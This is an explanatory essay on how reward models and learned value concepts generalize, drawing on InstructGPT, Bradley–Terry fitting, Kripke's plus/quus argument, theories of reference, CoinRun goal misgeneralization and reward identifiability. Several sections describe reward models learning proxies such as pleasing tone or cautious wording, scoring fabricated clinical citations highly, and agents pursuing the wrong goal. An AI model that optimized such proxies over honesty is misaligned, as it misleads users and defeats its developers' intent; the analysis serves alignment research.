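# How learned value concepts and reward models pick out their intended targets in new contexts

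## What does it mean to pick out a target for an AI system?

Developers who want an AI system to be honest, fair or harmless rarely know how to program the property in. Nobody has a procedure for computing whether an arbitrary answer is honest, for example. Developers instead collect examples of good behaviour, or human judgements about which of two outputs is better, and train a neural network until its outputs agree with what they collected. The intended target is whatever the developers want the system to respond to, such as honesty. If the training goes well, the system acquires a value concept, which is a learned way of sorting cases by an evaluative property. The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies, and the extension of "honest answer" includes answers that nobody has written yet. Training covers only a small part of that set. How the system will sort the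 rest is a practical question for engineers, and it resembles the old question in the philosophy of language of how a word comes to be about one thing rather than another.

### A reward model for honesty

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give honest answers. The developer hires raters to choose the better of two answers to each question. One question is whether an herbal tea lowers blood pressure. The first answer says the evidence is weak. The second cites a clinical trial that never took place. A rater who checks the citation prefers the first answer. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose, and then uses its scores to train the chatbot.

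OpenAI built InstructGPT, a set of chat-style models based on its language model GPT-3, in much this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless. They took "honest" to mean that a model should not fabricate information or mislead the user. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the method yields data quickly. To make the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number for each prompt and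 answer.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot answered prompts and shifted towards answers that scored higher. The reward model, rather than the human raters, scored the answers.

Most reward models rest on a formula for turning scores into choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are two answers, and r is the score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. If the honest answer about the tea scores 2.0 and the invented one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose the honest answer about 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the gap affects it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix a zero point, so they set the average score of the contractors' own answers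 to 0.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks the honest answer and 1.70 if the rater picks the invented one. In the second case, the training step pushes the two scores closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

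The formula long predates chatbots. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) traces it to work by Thurstone, Zermelo, and then Bradley and Terry, who assumed that people have an underlying preference and report it with some distortion. That assumption lets a statistician learn from contradictory judgements, but it also presupposes that a true score exists.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the presupposition and start from the comparisons alone. They prove that the ideal fit recovers the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, for the pairs that the data compare, provided that some assignment of scores can reproduce those probabilities. In the special case where winning and losing answers come independently from two separate pools, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability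 among the winners to its probability among the losers, with no term for honesty. For example, an answer twice as common among winners as among losers gets a score of ln 2, about 0.69.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences can be circular. A rater might prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No assignment of scores can match all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Fitting scores to them therefore produces only the closest approximation that scores allow.

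### Intention, data and response

It helps to keep apart what the designers intended, what the training data fit, and what the trained model responds to.

In the tea example the intention is honesty, but designers need a version of it that they can check, and that version differs somewhat from honesty. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they had no way to determine. They instead measured truthfulness, whether the model's statements about the world are true, and conceded that their two tests captured only a small part of it.

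The data consist of choices, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values as influences on them. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They also had to guess what someone else wanted, since other people had written most of the prompts. The training comparisons put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations the team asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it "really" cared about. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly described their method as aligning the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers.

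*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier case of the same gap. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where random guessing would give 25%. They warned that a model can fit its raters' judgements well without those judgements capturing "what we really care about".

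What the reward model responds to is a further matter. Something about an answer makes its score go up. It may be the honesty of the answer. But honest answers about thin evidence also tend to sound cautious, and a network that scored cautious wording would predict many of the same choices. Cautious wording would then be a proxy feature, one that went along with the intended target in training and can come apart from it later. Accuracy figures do not settle which it is. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, and both figures measure agreement with choices, whatever feature of the answers produced it. (When the data fit several targets equally well, philosophers speak of underdetermination.)

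So a project to train honesty can miss its target in more than one place. Raters may reward confident fabrications that they have no time to check, so the data don't match the intention. Even if raters choose honest answers every time, the reward model may learn to score answers on their caution instead. The chatbot is a separate network that learns from those scores, and it may learn something different from both.

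### When the cases change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Users cause some shifts, for example by asking about a subject that no rater saw. A question in Swahili would also be a shift for InstructGPT, because more than 96% of its training data was in English.

Training itself also puts the reward model in a new context. The reward model learns from a finite set of answers, and in the InstructGPT project most of those came from models that had only learned to imitate the contractors. Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot, so it writes answers unlike the ones in that set. The reward model has to score these answers even though they come from outside the distribution it learned on, which Raheja and Pochhi count among the method's basic approximations.

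Developers slow the drift with a second penalty. They reward the chatbot for

r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts and answers. In this expression π is the chatbot in training, π_ref is the version that the training started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi give the solution: the best chatbot by this standard produces each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

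In the tea example, if the starting chatbot was equally likely to give either answer, the trained one gives the honest answer about 4.5 times as often as the invented one with β = 1, and about 20 times as often with β = 0.5. A smaller β favors every high-scoring answer in the same way, including answers that score highly by mistake. It also lets the chatbot give answers very different from any that raters have compared. Collecting fresh comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and training the reward model again can help. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat this cycle indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the earlier models.

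### Examples and descriptions

People can convey a value through examples, by rating answers, or they can write it down. A descriptive specification states the wanted values in words, such as in a constitution (a list of principles for the system), a model specification (a developer's document on how its models should behave) or a rubric for grading answers. A one-line specification of honesty might read: "State only what you have good reason to believe, and do not try to create a false impression." A person or another model then has to apply that sentence to cases.

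In practice, projects mix the two methods. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for their raters and answered questions in a shared chat room. The 2019 project sent its raters instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made. In both projects, the raters received the description, but the reward model learned only from their choices.

A designer might specify honesty by writing a definition of it or by pointing at honest answers. These methods rely on different ideas of how a sign gets attached to a thing. Philosophers have worked out both ideas in detail, mostly for proper names. They call this attachment reference, the relation between a word, concept or internal state and the thing it is about.

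### Two accounts of reference

Descriptivism is the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces the classical version to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. If someone thinks of David Cameron as the British prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, they use the name to refer to whoever did that. His wife may associate a different description with the name and still refer to the same man. The view fits common sense. If a friend says that Boris likes to party and we ask which Boris, the friend will answer with a description, and that seems to settle which Boris they meant.

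But people can refer successfully with very poor descriptions. Saul Kripke's example was Richard Feynman. Many people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet when they ask who Feynman was, they are asking about him. False descriptions don't fix reference either. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If that description fixed the reference, Luke would mean Gödel when he said "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and he would be right. Instead, he would be saying something false about Peano.

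Descriptivists can answer the Feynman case with P. F. Strawson's suggestion that speakers can rely on the descriptions that experts in their community hold. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that speakers may lose any special authority over whom they are talking about.

Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed a different picture, the causal-historical theory. A name starts with a dubbing, when someone attaches it to an object, typically one in plain view. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on, and each use refers to the original object even if the speaker can't describe it correctly. Words for natural kinds work similarly. On Michael Devitt's account in *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), people attach "gold" to some samples, and the word then covers everything with the same internal structure, which for gold means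 atomic number 79. People could refer to gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers.

The theory still has to explain why some causal links pass on a name's reference and others do not. A person who learns the name "Napoleon" from history books and gives it to a hedgehog has a causal link to the general, but the new use refers to the hedgehog. Reference can also drift over time, even though the original dubbing stays fixed. Devitt responds that people ground a name in its bearer many times after the first encounter. Putnam added that reference depends partly on other speakers. Most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they defer to people who can.

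Kripke calls names rigid designators. A rigid designator picks out the same object in every possible world (every way things might have been) in which that object exists, and never picks out anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the standard example of "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as seen in the evening. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus, but if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description would have picked out Mars, while "Hesperus" would still have named Venus. The description can also pick out different objects at different times, for example if a passing comet outshines Venus for a week. Most descriptions are non-rigid in this way, though a few are rigid, such as "the successor of 2", which picks out 3 in every possible world. "The kind of answer that raters prefer" is non-rigid, since more gullible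 raters would have preferred other answers.

In a thought experiment about kinds, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like ours. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Before anybody knows chemistry, speakers on both planets have the same beliefs about the stuff they call "water" and draw the same inferences from the word. Yet the word refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids in each word's history. An English speaker could truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "water" already meant H2O before chemists analysed it, because the chemists made a discovery about water and did not change the word's meaning.

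## Can a finite set of examples fix one target?

On Putnam's account, speakers attach the word "water" to some samples, and the word then also covers all the water nobody has sampled. But the water in a bucket is a sample of H2O, of clear liquids, and of things people carry in buckets, and nothing in the bucket determines which of these classes the word should cover. Developers who train on examples have the same difficulty, because their examples of honest answers are also examples of many other things.

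Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this problem using number series. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16, while adding 2 and 4 in turn gives 10. They also offer a cubic formula that gives 2, 4, 8 and then 7004. Such formulas are easy to build. The expression n² − n + 2 equals 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) is zero for the same values of n. Adding k times the second expression to the first therefore leaves the first three terms unchanged and makes the fourth 14 + 6k, which is 7004 when k = 1165. Similarly, a designer can add a term to a reward model's score that is zero on all the training data.

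### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into an explicit argument in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picked a small one for convenience.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

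x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic says that if you want to go on using the word as you always have, you should answer 5.

1. Your past uses of "plus" are finite in number, and all of them fit quus as well as they fit plus.
2. If you meant plus and not quus, some fact about you made it so.
3. That fact must single out plus for all numbers, and it must show why 125 is the answer you ought to give, as well as the answer you do give.
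4. No fact about your behaviour or your mind does this.
5. So there is no fact about which function you meant.

The argument doesn't depend on arithmetic, so it also applies to words like "green" and "honest". It applies to what words mean now as well, since today's uses will be past uses tomorrow.

Most of the debate is about premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the long list of candidate facts that Kripke considers. Having learned a general instruction, such as "count out two heaps, push them together and count the result", doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as easily as "plus". Badea and Artus make the same point about programmed rules in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (2021). On their view, no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a programmer who adds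 a clarification only adds more words to interpret. A mental picture of adding doesn't help either, because you would still have to apply the picture to new numbers.

Some philosophers answer that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that can't be explained in simpler terms. Kripke rejected this answer, but it remains one of the two most discussed. It is not much use to an engineer, who could not check whether a network was in that state.

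### No fact, or no way to tell?

Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact determines which function you meant in your past sums. This is stronger than claiming that a record of those sums does not reveal the function, which leaves it possible that a better-informed observer could find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants you a perfect memory, faultless arithmetic and full access to your own mind and history. If you still cannot cite the fact that made plus the function you meant, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Kripke himself called the idea that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", and he spent the rest of the book looking for a way to avoid it.

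A developer can ignore the stronger claim for some purposes. A trained reward model computes a definite score for every answer it can read, so there is a fact about how it will score a new answer about herbal tea, and anyone who has the network can run it to find out. But the developer still has a problem if only the weaker claim is true, because the training data did not settle which of many scoring functions the network would end up with, and the developer usually cannot test it on every answer that matters.

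The stronger claim matters when the finished model gives a high score to a soothing lie. We could call it a model of honesty that has made a mistake or a model of soothing language that is working perfectly. Both descriptions fit the same list of scores, and Kripke's sceptic would say that nothing makes one true rather than the other. A network's lack of a mind does not exempt it from this argument. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted that the argument applies to anything that supposedly has content, mental or not.

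### Replies to the sceptic

The other much-discussed answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke replied that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that you have no disposition at all for such numbers, so the objection is not about ignorance.

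Defenders can say that you could have a disposition to add that your short life prevents you from showing, just as salt is soluble even though it will not dissolve in saturated water. But it is hard to decide what counts as interference. If we say that death would interrupt your adding, rather than your quadding, we have already assumed that you were adding. The theory also has trouble accounting for mistakes. A child who always forgets to carry is disposed to give 15 for 8 + 17, and on the simplest version of the theory the child is correctly computing some other function. Similarly, if a reward model's target is whatever it tends to score highly, its scores can never be wrong about honesty.

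Another reply appeals to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Plus is simpler than quus, so a learner that prefers simple functions will choose plus. This fails as an answer to Kripke, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact for the hypotheses to describe. (Some philosophers go further and hold that addition is the more natural function in itself, whatever learners prefer.) The reply is a good answer to the weaker claim, and machine learning could not work without inductive bias. But the data then only partly determine the target, and language models fine-tuned on identical data can end up with different values. The bias also may not favor honesty over cautious wording.

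A more technical reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner sees more and more data and may change its guess. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer. Take the claim that every number in an endless sequence is positive. A learner can start by guessing "true" and switch to "false" at the first number that is not positive, so it changes its guess at most once. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, reject this reply because it assumes that the words keep a constant meaning while the sequence grows, which is what the sceptic disputes. We can add the practical problem that the learner can never be sure the claim is true, even if it is.

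Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, answers that meaning depends on a community. We can properly say that a speaker means plus if her answers have agreed with ours in enough cases, and we correct her if she gives an odd one. Barman and colleagues accept much of this but think it applies differently to people and models. A speaker lives among others who keep correcting her, while a model under evaluation is tested on a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. Reward modelling is a little closer to this ongoing correction, since developers can collect new comparisons and retrain, as the InstructGPT team did. But raters correct only the answers they see, and even if agreement among people settles what "honest" covers, it doesn't put that standard into the network.

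### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues applied Kripke's argument to language models and tested them on addition. They chose addition because longer numbers change the size of the problem without changing the rule. They fine-tuned several models, typically on 50,000 made-up sums each, using numbers up to a set length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

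| Model | Longest numbers in training | Added help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | none | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
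| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B could add 15-digit numbers but almost never 16- or 17-digit ones. Two kinds of help made a large difference to the smallest Qwen model. In one, the researchers gave the model extra numerical features and trained it to keep track of things like carries. In the other, they labeled each digit with its column. The labels contain no procedure for adding or carrying, yet with them the model got about a third of the longest sums right instead of none. Barman and colleagues conclude that this added bias was the main reason the model could extend the examples.

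Giving a model the procedure did not solve the problem either. The team wrote out a rule for adding one column at a time, with the carry, and asked models to show each step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. So even when the rule is in the prompt, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has followed it.

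Barman and colleagues argue that a model which had learned the rule should degrade gradually as it runs short of memory or precision, and that sudden collapse is what the plus/quus problem "predicts". This seems too strong. Kripke's argument shows that past sums are compatible with many continuations, but it does not predict which one a learner will adopt. It would apply equally to a model that added perfectly up to a thousand digits. Some of the collapse may also occur because the network cannot represent numerals longer than any it has seen. The improvement from column labels suggests this, and Barman and colleagues concede that their tests do not fully separate this problem from a failure to apply the rule.

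The experiment does show that finite examples can leave the target open in practice, not only in philosophical arguments. Networks trained in the ordinary way fit the examples almost perfectly but fail on numbers one or two digits longer, and the length at which they fail changes when someone adds structure that the examples lack.

### Tests of abstraction

If a high score on particular cases does not show that a model has the rule, one could ask the model to state the rule. Barman and colleagues did this with 214 school-level word problems. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to give the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a different story with the same structure. In that story, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for $17 each.

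Two models with similar ordinary scores performed differently on this test. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the new problems directly and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they had to work through their own formulas, Qwen3-32B solved 86.9% and Qwen3-8B solved 72.0%. With much more extreme numbers, these figures fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The errors usually came from applying the formulas rather than from the formulas themselves. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 problems, and it applied the formula correctly to 181 of them with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the extreme ones.

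The tests partly measure arithmetic, since a person without a calculator would also make more mistakes with awkward numbers. The researchers also supplied the variables, so the models did not have to decide what to abstract from. Barman and colleagues describe the tests as narrow, and allow that tools or step-by-step supervision might extend the range. The models they name are open ones up to the size of Llama-3.1-70B, well behind the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages will soon be out of date. The tests also do not concern values. The researchers chose addition and word problems because anyone can check the answers, whereas with honesty it would be harder even to notice when a model started to go wrong.

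### Scores that no comparison can distinguish

For reward models we can work out exactly what the data leave open. Take any reward r(x,y) and add some function of the prompt x alone:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so the gap between their new scores is

r′(x,y1) − r′(x,y2) = r(x,y1) + f(x) − r(x,y2) − f(x) = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)

The Bradley–Terry probability therefore stays the same, whatever f is. A reward model could add 100 points to every answer about medicine and take 50 from every answer about tax, and no quantity of comparisons would reveal it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such rewards equivalent. (Their method trains a chatbot on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.)

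They also show that this freedom is harmless for training, because equivalent rewards lead to the same chatbot. The best chatbot under the usual penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies this by e^(f(x)/β) for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The freedom would cause trouble only if someone compared scores across prompts, for example by blocking every answer that scores below 3.

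### When two features always go together

Other kinds of freedom do change what the chatbot learns. Suppose an answer has two features, honesty and a pleasing tone, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is a weighted sum:

r = a·honesty + b·pleasing tone

Suppose also that the two always go together in training, so every comparison sets an honest, pleasing answer against a dishonest, unpleasant one. The first scores a + b and the second scores 0. If raters choose the first 88% of the time, the best fit has a + b = 2, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The data determine nothing else about a and b.

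In use, the reward model gives a score of a to an honest but blunt answer and a score of b to a false but pleasing one. The predicted chance that raters prefer the honest answer is therefore σ(a − b).

| Weights (a, b) | Training pairs: honest and pleasing answer preferred | New pair: honest, blunt answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

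All three models have the same accuracy on the training data and on any test set drawn from the same source. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them, for the same reason as in the number series. The score with weights (2 − b, b) differs from the score with weights (2, 0) by b·(pleasing tone − honesty), which is zero for every answer where the two features agree.

The network's inductive bias need not favor honesty. A common bias is toward small weights, which training often encourages with a penalty on a² + b². Among weights that sum to 2, the penalty is smallest at (1, 1), where the model scores blunt truth and pleasing falsehood equally. If the network's internal signal for tone is three times as strong as its signal for honesty, which is plausible because tone is easy to detect, then under the same penalty tone contributes 1.8 of the 2 points. The chance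 of preferring the honest answer in the new pair is then about 0.17.

The remedy is to compare answers that each have only one of the features. If raters prefer the blunt honest answer to the pleasing false one 73% of the time, then a − b = 1, and together with a + b = 2 this gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. With k features, a designer needs k kinds of comparison whose feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This works only if the score is a weighted sum of features that the designer has thought of. For example, a designer who has not listed cautious wording as a feature will not collect the pairs that separate it from honesty.

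The video game CoinRun provided an early demonstration of the same problem. An agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same rewards. When the coin was moved, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging enemies as competently as before. A success rate alone can hide this failure. In a version of the test in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

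A modest amount of variety fixed the problem in CoinRun, where the designers were lucky enough to know which feature to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere. Those training levels did not cover every position, so the agent's bias must have led it to generalize to the rest, this time as the designers wanted.

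### What unlimited comparisons would identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how far comparisons could narrow down the reward function if the data had no gaps. They consider tasks that unfold over many steps. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and moves to a next state, and the reward may depend on all three. The researchers group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function in the group would give the same result there.

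In their most favorable case, raters compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps, and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to total reward. Such data determine the reward of every step that can occur in that environment. If raters can compare only complete runs from the start, the data determine less. Suppose the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, with suitable discounting. If all starting states have the same bonus, the totals for all runs shift by the same amount, so the raters' choices don't change. This is close to adding f(x) in the chatbot case, and it also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

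Perfect raters would reveal less than fallible ones. If a rater always picks the better run, we learn which total is higher but not by how much, since rewards ten times as large would produce the same choices. But if the rater errs more often when the totals are close, we can estimate the gap from the error rate. In the two-feature example, we inferred that a + b was 2 and not 20 from the 12% of choices that favored the run with the lower total.

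These results rest on strong assumptions. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, a finite number of states, and raters whose mistakes follow the formula exactly, though they note that human data rarely fit such models perfectly. They also let the raters compare everything that can happen, which would include the blunt honest answer and the pleasing false one. So the ambiguity in the two-feature example comes from the pairs that nobody collected, rather than from a defect of comparisons in general. This agrees with Pukdee and colleagues, who recovered raters' preferences only for the pairs in the data.

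A reward that fits an expert's behavior in one environment can give the wrong values in another. Suppose an agent learns its reward by watching an expert, and one of the expert's actions leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Outcomes worth 1 and 1 would lead to the same choices as outcomes worth 10 and −8, since both pairs average 1. If the second outcome occurs nine times out of ten in a new environment, the action is still worth 1 under the first pair, but under the second it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment changes the odds, a reward that fits such data perfectly can give an action any value. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as on the action. Comparisons of single steps avoid this problem, but they provide no information about steps that were impossible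 in the old environment and become possible in the new one.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that two data sources with different blind spots narrow down the target more together than either does alone. They recommend collecting data from several environments, because most sources seem to have similar blind spots within a single environment.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

All of this assumes that we know how people's choices relate to their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They represent a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer has to work out both R and p from the behaviour, p(R), alone, though the paper assumes the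 observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Someone who always tells the truth may value honesty and act on it, value deceit and always act against that value, or want nothing and tell the truth out of habit.

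Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the true one, even though most people would say that the first explanation is simpler. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The silly explanations have very short programs, because each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. One such explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and is perfectly rational. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the true explanation adds only a few symbols to its program, so program length can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

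The argument depends on which programming language we use to measure length, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations like reversing a sign have short programs. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the silly ones. Their reason is that a sensible account of a person has to include many details about biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and people disagree about which behaviour counts as biased.

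They conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People can judge each other's wishes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula contains one as well. If we reversed the sign of every score and assumed that raters tend to pick the answer they value less, the formula would fit the data equally well. It excludes this possibility by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer and that their mistakes are random. If a rater reliably falls for invented clinical trials, those mistakes are not random, and under the formula they will count as a preference for invented trials.

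## What would make a reward model be about one thing rather than another?

A reward model that learns from a rater who is fooled by invented clinical trials will give high scores to answers that cite them. Whether those scores are mistakes depends on what they are about. They could be about whether an answer is honest, whether raters believe it is honest, or how raters will rate it. Two answers are enough to distinguish these three possibilities.

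| The model gives a high score to | If scores are about honesty | If scores are about what raters believe honest | If scores are about the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented trial that raters believe and choose | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| An invented trial that raters see through but choose because it is reassuring | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

Philosophers have several theories of what makes a thought or symbol be about one thing rather than another. A useful theory here should single out one of these readings and allow for mistakes. The simplest causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, does not allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that a cat is there. Since a fox caused the belief, the theory would count it as a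 belief about cats or small foxes, and therefore as true. The dispositional reply to Kripke's sceptic had the same defect.

### Causal history

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a similar question about SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses borrowers. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and her bank gives SmartCredit about 100,000 numbers describing her finances and social media activity. The network outputs 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000, and the bank turns her down. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but she still doesn't understand.

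On Cappelen and Dever's view, Lucie and the bank are wrong to look inside the network for what its output means. If a short program prints that 5009 is prime after trying every smaller divisor, we can tell from the code why the output is about primes. A trained network contains no such readable procedure. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for meaning inside it to looking for a banknote's value in its fibres. A banknote has value because of what people do with it, and they think an output has meaning largely because of the system's history and surroundings. This position is called externalism. Putnam's claim that "water" refers to H2O because of what fills our rivers is an example.

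Kripke's account of names is also externalist, but it does not fit SmartCredit as it stands. SmartCredit never points at a risky borrower and calls him "high risk", and it has no intention of using the phrase as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract pattern that people and machines could both fit. They treat training as the counterpart of a dubbing. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function measures how well the network's outputs match the labels, and training adjusts the network's connections to improve the match. They propose that enough rounds of this process anchor the outputs to the property of being high risk.

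If we replace "high risk" with "honest" in Cappelen and Dever's proposal, training on raters' choices would anchor a reward model to honesty. But they call the proposal schematic and leave open several questions that affect what the model is about.

The training labels can leave it unclear what a network is about. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of borrowers by whether they defaulted, and wrongly marks three who repaid, A, B and C, as high risk. If what Pat meant by the label determines what the network is about, it is about high risk. If the property shared by the borrowers labelled high risk determines it, the network may be about being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Pat also makes up some borrowers to get more data. Nobody can check whether a fictional person would have defaulted, so those labels may only record who Pat thinks is high risk.

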